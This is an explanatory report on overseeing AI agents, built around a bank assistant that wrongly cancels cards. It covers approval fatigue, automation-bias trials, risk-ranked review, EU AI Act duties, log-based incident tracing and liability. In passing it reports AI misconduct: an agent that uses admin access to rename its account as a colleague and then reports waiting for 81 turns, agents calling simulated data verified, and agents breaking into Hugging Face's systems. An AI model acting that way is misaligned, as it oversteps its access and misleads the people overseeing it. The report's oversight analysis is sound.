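A good approval screen helps only if people read it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands they approve are probably harmless, so the rate alone does not prove that people are careless. But Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

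Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had none of their own work at risk, so real developers may be more careful. The comparison also favours the automatic check, because the danger was visible in the planted commands themselves. A cancellation based on an outdated page looks normal to a person, and probably to an automatic check too. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

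If the bank's approvers were as inattentive as these testers, reviewing cancellations would cost more than it saved. With 5% of cancellations wrong and each error costing $510, catching 13.6% of the errors saves about $3.50 per cancellation, while each review costs $6. Reviewers have to catch at least 24% of the errors to break even.

The same Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Plans may need more correction than commands, but they also come less often and before any work has started. When the assistant moves a customer's regular payments to a new account, the bank could therefore ask her to approve one list of payments at the start instead of answering a prompt for each. The harness would then have to block any payment that differs from the list.

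Reducing the number of prompts does not necessarily make people more careful with those that remain. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. In a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and asked people about the other ten. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions.

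A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. Their blocking rate was about 20 points lower than that of people who were asked to approve every action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when asked. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since nearly everyone allowed an unrequested call to confirm a flight. Yan also assigned some of the third group without randomisation. Still, the result suggests that a rule such as "ask a person before cancelling" is incomplete unless the bank also specifies when that person should refuse.

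People can also miss errors after several minutes of work. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people who used a coding agent to write short programs. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. Participants found and fixed 28 of these 71 defects. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to which approvals need a second look.

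Even after a visible failure, people may be careful only briefly. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a task with an obvious failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These groups are small, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but a bank should not expect the caution that follows an incident to last.

### Wrong advice to trained doctors

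Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, and training does not reliably prevent it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted the recommendations.

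Part of the 14-point difference may come from losing good advice rather than from following bad advice, because the comparison group had good advice on all six cases and the other group had it on only three. A third group with no advice would have separated the two effects.

An older study of 27 radiologists found a larger effect. As *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it, Dratsch and colleagues showed the radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Although the radiologists had the images in front of them, the share of mammograms that inexperienced ones rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the suggested rating was wrong. For very experienced ones, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

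Explaining a model's advice may not stop reviewers from being misled when the advice is wrong. *AI Consilium (2026)* summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect.

### Conditions under which review helps

Other studies found much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation (2026)* includes a randomised trial in which pathologists examined lung samples with and without an image model. Of the 5,264 predictions they were shown, 120 were wrong, and only 12 readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. The mammogram study used a different task and deliberate, more frequent errors, so it is hard to tell why the radiologists were so much easier to mislead. Both studies used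 images, and neither tested a language model.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in ordinary medical practice, in which doctors' notes showed no detectable difference between cases with and without the chatbot's help. This is evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot's output wholesale, but it gives little indication of whether they would have caught a planted error.

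A warning about the specific case can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings came from three language models of different families. At the bank, all three might read the same outdated policy page, so the warning should also use independent facts, such as the page's status and whether the customer has answered the question about transactions.

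Reviewers' knowledge of the work matters too. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference. So an approver who knows the card policy well may be more useful than one who knows the assistant well.

Successful reviews also took longer, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 for those that missed the defect. Reviewers spent some of the extra time repairing the code, so more time would not necessarily mean more detections. But a daily target that leaves approvers 20 seconds per case would make careful checking impossible.

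Participants fixed 28% of the defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. Everyone received the same feedback, so practice may explain part of the increase. Still, telling approvers which of last week's decisions turned out to be wrong takes little effort, and they may never learn what they missed otherwise.

Approvers could also make their own decision before seeing the assistant's proposal. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors recorded their own answers first. The assistant then led them to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones. That study had no group that saw the advice first, so it cannot show that the order helped. *AI Consilium* describes another randomised trial, by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors did better than with conventional resources whether the AI's opinion came before or after their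 own. The best reason for deciding first is that it leaves a record of how often the approver changes a decision to match the assistant's, and how often the change is a mistake.

### Which cases people should review

Careful review takes time, so the bank has to choose which cases to send to people. In this invented example, the assistant proposes 2,000 actions a day, 100 of them are wrong, and each review takes two minutes. Reviewing everything takes 67 hours a day, the work of more than eight full-time employees. If the reviewers' attention falls so far that they catch only 40% of the errors, they stop 40 wrong actions a day and miss the other 60.

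Now suppose software ranks the cases by risk, and the riskiest 10% contain 60 of the errors. Reviewing those 200 cases takes 6.7 hours. If reviewers catch 75% of those errors, they stop 45, which is more than before, in a tenth of the time.

The higher detection rate is an assumption, based on reviewers having fewer cases, 30% of which contain an error instead of 5%. It is close to the best result from Hossain and colleagues, whose volunteers stopped 76% of forbidden requests when half of all requests were forbidden. The 40% figure is close to the share of defects that Dissanayake's participants fixed. Anthropic's testers did far worse than either group. The bank can measure its own rate by adding known wrong cases to the queue, with the card database disconnected for those cases.

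The advantage also depends on the ranking. If reviewers catch 75% of the errors they see, the results are:

| Errors among the riskiest 200 cases | Errors stopped per day |
|---|---|
| 10 (no better than choosing at random) | 7.5 |
| 30 | 22.5 |
| 53 | 40 |
| 60 | 45 |
| 80 | 60 |

To match reviewing everything, the ranking has to place at least 53 (40 / 0.75) of the 100 errors among those 200 cases. A worse ranking would let more errors through, but it might still be worth using because it saves 60 hours a day.

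Several signals are better for ranking cases by risk than the model's stated confidence, including whether the action is irreversible, whether a policy changed recently, whether two sources disagree and whether a required fact is missing from the context. These signals can fail together. If nobody has recorded that the lost-card policy changed, every cancellation based on the old page could be ranked as low-risk.

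The bank should therefore also review a random sample of the 1,800 cases that the ranking leaves out. In the example, these contain 40 errors, or 2.2%. Checking 50 a day takes another 1.7 hours and covers 1,000 cases in 20 working days, which should include about 22 errors. If careful reviewers find 60, the ranking is missing far more errors than the bank assumed.

Reviewers also refuse some correct actions. At the 14% rate found with the best screen in the Hossain study, they would refuse about 270 correct actions a day if they reviewed everything, compared with 20 if they reviewed only the riskiest tenth. The affected customers would have to wait or ask again.

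More than half of the errors still go through with either method, 60 a day with full review and 55 with the ranking. That may be tolerable for freezes, which staff can lift. For cancellations, the bank should either enforce preconditions in code that stop most wrong proposals before review or withhold the cancellation tool from the model.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must suit the system's risks, its degree of autonomy and the setting where it is used.

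As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure

Under the EU AI Act, two qualified people must separately confirm a match from most remote biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

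These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. According to National Law Review, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For high-risk AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Act also has a grace period for some systems already on the market, so a company should check whether its system qualifies.

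An assistant that only freezes and cancels lost cards probably falls outside the high-risk categories, but one that assesses whether a customer can have a loan normally would not. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. But an approver who sees only "Policy requires immediate cancellation" cannot interpret the output correctly or tell when to override it, so a bank that relied on such a screen for loan decisions would struggle to show that its oversight was effective.

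## Tracing a wrong action back to the context error behind it

A customer phones her bank because its AI assistant cancelled her card when she had only mislaid it. An employee can apologise and order a replacement in five minutes, but if an old policy page caused the mistake, the assistant will make it again with the next customer. The bank has to find out what the assistant read, how that led to the cancellation and which other customers the same error affected.

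### Stopping the tool and saving the evidence

The bank should first prevent the mistake from being repeated by switching off the assistant's tool for cancelling cards, pausing any cancellations it has scheduled, and halting runs that already have the suspect page in their context. It should leave the tool for freezing cards on, because customers who lose a card in the meantime still need it. Restarting the assistant achieves little, since a new run loads the same documents and notes.

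Next, before anyone corrects the policy page, somebody should copy the run's log, the document store, the search index, the agent's notes and the account records. Overwriting the page without a saved copy destroys the best evidence of what the assistant read. Many systems also delete logs automatically after a few weeks, so someone has to suspend the deletion. The model's own explanation, like the PocketOS agent's "confession", cannot replace the log.

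### What the log has to contain

Investigators depend on what the system recorded at the time. For the lost card, they need at least the following:

| Record | In the lost-card case | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's messages and standing instructions | "I've lost my card" | Whether the request contained a false assumption |
| Search query and ranked results | "Lost card procedure", with the old page first | Whether the search missed the current page |
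| Text and version of each passage | The old page as the model received it | Whether the model had the right rule |
| Notes from earlier runs | None | Whether a false belief came from another case |
| Tool calls and results, including errors | Card active, no request for transactions | Which facts the model had and which it never looked up |
| Arguments of each write action | Card identifier, reason "lost" | Whether the action matched the decision |
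| Checks and approvals | Form check passed, no human approval | Who could have stopped the action and what they saw |
| Model version and settings | The version in use that day | Whether a rerun is a fair comparison |

The system should save the text the model retrieved, not just the page's title or address, because somebody may have changed the page since. A version number can replace the saved text only if the store keeps old versions. For approvals, the system should save the approver's name, their decision and the screen they saw.

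These logs contain private customer data, so the bank has to restrict access and eventually delete them. But it should keep them for longer than it usually takes to discover a mistake, which can be weeks.

### The earliest deviation

The visible symptom can be a long way from its cause. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. Instead of looking Alex up, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. For the next 81 turns, until the run ended, it reported that it was still waiting.

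An engineer who saw only the waiting might add a time limit. That would shorten the run, but the agent would still rename an account it should not change. The fix has to address the decision to rename the account, which was the first wrong step that led to the failure.

Investigators work backwards from the wrong action to find that step. At each step, they ask whether the model had the right information and whether its output followed from that information. In the lost card case, the run first went wrong at the search, which returned the old page but not the current one. The underlying fault is in the publishing process, outside the run. Investigators can set aside mistakes that the agent corrected in time to prevent harm.

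### Ignored evidence in 95 failed runs

Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents share a task. Eighty-eight came from Who&When, a public collection of runs in which agents answer research questions, and seven came from a second collection that includes programming tasks. Anthropic's Claude read each log in full and recorded the earliest error that led to the failure, any evidence against that error, and how the agents responded.

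In the Who&When runs, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In 42% of all 95 runs, the fault was a wrong decision made with adequate information. In 26%, an agent invented a fact, a result or an input for a tool, and in 11% it misread or dropped something it had observed.

People had marked the decisive mistake in each Who&When run. Claude placed the fault earlier than they did in 37 of the 88 runs, usually because a plan or a list of facts contained the wrong assumption before an agent acted on it.

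In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), the agents received the evidence but did not act on it. They never mentioned it in 41 of these 60 runs, and in the other 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent, for example, noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

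An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 29 runs, and agents responded in 34, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses removed all the false information from the system, and only four removed part of it. Agents typically changed their next action without correcting the false information that had caused the problem.

Claude also judged which controls could have both detected each fault and reached the information it had corrupted. More than one could apply to a run:

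| Control | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads evidence the agents did not use | 74% |
| Goals, limits and required evidence fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the live environment | 43% |
| Rules for ending stalled runs | 40% |
| Recording the source of each stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |
| Rules enforced while the agent runs | 32% |
| Tests of the result | 21% |
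| Rules for coordination between agents | 19% |
| Separating trusted instructions from other information | 4% |
| Returning to a saved checkpoint | 1% |

Recording sources was the most direct control in 20 runs, more than any other control, mainly because a ban on storing claims without a source would have rejected invented facts. The figure for checkpoints is probably low because a control had to detect the fault, which a checkpoint cannot do. Asked separately, Claude judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

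These percentages are rough. Claude, a language model, made the judgements, and Wang and colleagues report no figures for its agreement with human annotators using the same instructions. In 59% of the Who&When runs, Claude placed the fault within one step of the existing human label, but Claude and the human annotators were answering slightly different questions. Claude had the information that each run had failed, which a judge watching a live run would lack. Nobody reran the tasks with the controls in place.

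The sample is also a poor match for the bank. The agents worked in sandboxes, and in 92 of the 95 runs no action touched a shared or outside system. Only one fault began in an outside system, the category that would probably include an outdated page. All the runs were failures, so the study cannot show how often agents ignore contrary evidence in successful runs. A control that stopped the assistant at every contradiction might block many correct actions.

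A text search of the original logs, which required no judgement from Claude, showed that the model provider's content filter had cut off the coordinating agent in 26 of 58 runs of a system called Magentic-One. In 25 of these, the harness then produced a final answer that no agent had written. The human labelers blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of those 25 runs. An investigator without the harness's error messages could easily make the same mistake.

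### Failures that better tools can prevent

Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, studied tasks closer to the bank's, such as changing flight bookings, returning purchases and managing medical records. They examined 142 failed runs and marked the first subtask that went wrong in each, ignoring slips that the agent corrected and that did not affect the result. They treated deciding whether the rules allow a booking change and making the change as separate subtasks, because errors in the two need different repairs.

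The failures fell into six types. An agent could fail to find the information it needed, lose track of where it was in the system, or mishandle a tool's output. It could also break a business rule, ignore the user's instructions, or reach its limit on turns or text. Failures to find information made up 27% to 30% of all failures, depending on the model.

Song and colleagues then improved the tools without changing the models. They made the tools return more of the surrounding information and report changes of state explicitly, and they moved ranking and rule-checking into ordinary code. On tasks they had not used to design the changes, success rates rose by 6.7% to 12.5% on average. Testing a remedy this way gives better evidence than judging that it would have worked. But the test had only 20 tasks for each kind of work, and the main models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3, are now old.

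Like Leung and colleagues' 16 types of retrieval error, these six leave out documents that are wrong. An investigator who applied them to the lost card case would record a failure to find the current page. The bank could then improve the search but leave the old page in the store.

### Using a model to find the first error

Reading logs is slow. Seven experts each spent more than 300 hours checking and labelling runs for *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The resulting benchmark, TELBench, has 1,000 logs from agents that research questions online, each divided into 12 segments on average. When the researchers simply gave four models the full log, the models found the first harmful segment in only 10% to 16% of cases. Choosing a segment at random would be right about 8% of the time.

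The researchers' method, DRIFT, lists the claims the agent relied on, checks each one against the evidence in the log and traces which later steps used the unsupported ones. It raised accuracy to 20–24% overall, but only to 7–12% on the 400 hardest logs. Finding an error does not necessarily explain a failure, because 37% of the successful runs in the larger collection from which the benchmark came also contained errors.

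Errors are harder to trace in longer logs. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) tested newer models on five benchmarks. On the three with the longest logs, Claude Opus 4.8's scores fell as the logs grew. The researchers found that models tend to settle on a plausible cause before reading all the evidence. On 50 failures with a median log of 286,000 tokens, Opus 4.8 had an F1 score of 0.47 for identifying the type of the first important error. F1 combines the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of real errors it found, and a perfect score is 1. Repeatedly prompting the model to challenge its diagnosis and look for unread evidence raised the score to 0.61.

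The same prompts made results worse on short logs, where the model had already read nearly everything. On Who&When, GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.52 to 0.44. Taking a majority vote of four separate diagnoses also did worse than a single diagnosis on one benchmark with long logs, scoring 0.43 compared with 0.48 with Opus 4.8.

Human investigators also need several passes through a large log. Raj and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators recovered more than 70,000 messages and files, and with each reading they found evidence they had missed before.

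The bank can avoid much of this work if its log includes document versions. Code can then list every passage the assistant read and flag any that the bank had withdrawn or replaced. A model may still suggest other causes, but investigators should test each suggestion before acting on it.

### Rerunning the case with one change

A rerun tests whether the suspected cause makes a difference. The investigators restore a copy of the card database to its state just before the cancellation, load the saved context and run the same model version with the same settings 20 times. The assistant wrongly cancels the card in 17 of those runs. They then replace only the old policy page with the current one and run the case another 20 times. The assistant cancels the card once.

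The difference is 80 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 52 to 91. If the page had no effect, a gap this large would occur less than once in a million such tests. The current page would have prevented about 16 of the 17 wrong cancellations, so the old page very probably caused the original wrong cancellation too.

In this test, investigators repeat one customer's case to explain one event, whereas the pass-through test runs many customers' cases. The 80 points therefore do not apply to other customers.

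If the assistant still cancelled the card in 9 of 20 runs with the current page, there would probably be a second cause, such as a stored note that repeats the old rule. The investigators would remove the note next, then try both changes together. If the assistant wrongly cancelled the card in one of the 20 runs with each page, the original mistake may have been a rare one unrelated to the page, or the rerun may have left out something important. Twenty runs are too few to study rare mistakes, because an error that occurs in 5% of runs would not appear in 36% of 20-run tests.

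When a log contains several errors, one may have caused another. *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) tests these links by repairing the earlier error and rerunning the task from there to see whether the later one disappears. A rerun counts only if a check confirms that the repair worked. Every tool result stays as it was in the original run, so any change must come from the repair and the agent's later reasoning.

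For the lost card, the investigators need a working copy of the database instead of fixed tool results. With the current page in its context, the assistant should look up recent transactions, but the original log has no result for that request because the assistant never made it.

Swapping the page also leaves the search untested. After the bank repairs the document store, somebody should rerun the request from the customer's first message and confirm that the search now returns the current page.

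### Correcting every copy of the false belief

Removing the old page from the store may not remove every copy of its contents. The search index may still contain its passages, and a cache may hold results from before the removal. The old rule may also be in summaries, example conversations in the assistant's instructions, notes from earlier cases or messages to other agents. A second assistant, perhaps one that helps branch staff, may have its own copy of the whole store.

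The investigators can search all of these places for distinctive phrases from the old page, but a model may have reworded the rule. "Lost cards: cancel at once" and "customer lost card, cancelled per policy" share few words with a formal policy. Recorded links between facts and conclusions make the search more reliable. In their study of the 95 runs, Wang and colleagues propose that an agent's memory record the version of each source, the time of each observation and the conclusions that depend on it. When a fact changes, software can find and invalidate those conclusions.

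The bank should archive the old page, as it would any superseded policy, and correct the card records. The status "cancelled" is accurate, but the reason should be changed to "cancelled in error" so that nobody later treats the case as an example to follow.

### Finding the other affected customers

The bank should look for the other affected customers without waiting for complaints. At the rates in the earlier example, 500 of 10,000 requests had the old page in the context, and 220 of those ended in a wrong action. If 30 of those customers complained, the bank would hear about only roughly one mistake in seven.

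Reviewers can find all 500 requests by searching the logs for that version of the page. They then compare each action with the policy that applied on the day. They may have to contact some customers, because the assistant never asked them whether they recognised their recent transactions. The search should also cover notes and summaries based on the page, since a later run may have used the old rule without retrieving the page.

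The search should go back to the day the new policy took effect, even if the first complaint came weeks later. If some logs from that period no longer exist, the bank can list cancellations with the reason "lost" from the card database. That list will include many correct cancellations, so reviewing it will take longer.

### What incident counts can show

Public counts give some idea of how widely agents cause harm. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Cyera reviewed more than 7,200 public reports and verified 344 cases between September 2023 and May 2026. In 188 of them, an autonomous AI system harmed an organisation without an outside attacker.

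This is evidence that such harm occurs repeatedly, and companies can use individual cases to decide which failures to test for. But the count can't be used to estimate how likely an agent is to cause harm, because nobody knows how many agents were running or how many actions they took. Companies also have little reason to publicise their mistakes, and a deleted database is more likely to become public than a wrongly cancelled card. An increase in reports is hard to interpret too, because if reports doubled while the use of agents quadrupled, the rate of reported incidents would have halved.

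Cyera sells security products for AI systems, so it benefits from a high case count, and it also decided which cases to count. An organisation with nothing to sell would not have that conflict of interest, but its count would still lack the total number of actions.

The bank knows how many actions its own assistant takes, so it can turn its internal count of mistakes into a rate, such as wrong cancellations per 1,000 proposed. It should record whether a complaint, an audit or a log search revealed each mistake. Otherwise, the extra mistakes found by the first thorough search could look like a rise in the error rate.

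### Who answers for the loss

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is an early case about a company's liability for its own assistant's mistakes. The airline's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, although another page on the same website ruled this out. The airline argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answer. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered it to pay about C$800. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that the passenger had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another.

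*When your AI agent makes a financial mistake*, Insure Your Agent's insurance guide for small businesses, goes too far in taking the case as confirmation that operators are responsible for what their agents tell customers, whatever caused the error. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and this one depended on a lack of reasonable care. It also concerned a false statement, not an action the chatbot took. Still, a company whose assistant cancels a card has an even weaker argument that the customer should have checked first, because she had no chance to. If a court asks whether the bank took reasonable care, the bank's document reviews, tests and response to earlier incidents will be important evidence.

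Responsibility is less clear when a customer's own agent spends the money. In *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, Lichtenberg (2026) gives the example of an agent that is supposed to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars but loses it on an unauthorised bet. He reports that researchers argue nobody currently has to repay the customer. That may be true in this example, but existing American payment rules could help in some other cases.

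Regulation E limits people's liability for unauthorised or incorrect electronic transfers if they tell their bank promptly, as Bessette and Clarke explain in *What Is Regulation E and How Does It Impact Your Bank Account?* It is unclear whether a transfer by the customer's own agent counts as unauthorised. Backbase's *AI in banking* compares using an agent to giving a friend a card to buy a sandwich. If the friend buys a Tesla instead, the bank doesn't have to refund the money, and the same exception could apply to a shopping agent. Backbase sells software to banks, and its article gives an expert's interpretation, not a court ruling.

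Credit cards come under different rules. According to the law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a card payment counts as authorised if the person who started it had actual, implied or apparent authority. An agent that exceeded its instructions arguably still had such authority. The customer may still dispute a purchase that she did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, in which case the merchant usually bears the loss. Commercial payment orders and all wire transfers come under state law, so a company whose agent pays the wrong supplier cannot assume it has a consumer's protections.

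A buyer might also try to cancel the contract on the grounds of mistake. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) lists the conditions from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law. The mistake must concern a basic assumption behind the contract and have a material effect that harms the buyer, and the buyer must not bear the risk of it. It must also be true that the seller knew or had reason to know of the mistake, or that enforcing the contract would be extremely unfair.

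Suppose a purchasing agent reads an outdated stock record and orders 500 printers for an office of five people. A seller that knew the size of the office might have reason to suspect a mistake. An order for eight printers instead of five would look normal, and the buyer would probably have to keep them. A court might also decide that a company accepts the risk of an agent's mistakes when it lets the agent place orders unchecked.

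American Banker reports that it is uncertain how banks will handle errors and disputes when agents make purchases. In October 2026, Bramwell still called the legal protections "murky" in *Can You Get Your Money Back*. Better records alone do not settle who pays. Luitel (2026) points out in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* that tracking the spending does not help someone whose agent buys something they never approved. Until the rules are clearer, a company that offers such an agent should state in its contract who bears the loss when the agent exceeds its instructions, and save those instructions with every payment.
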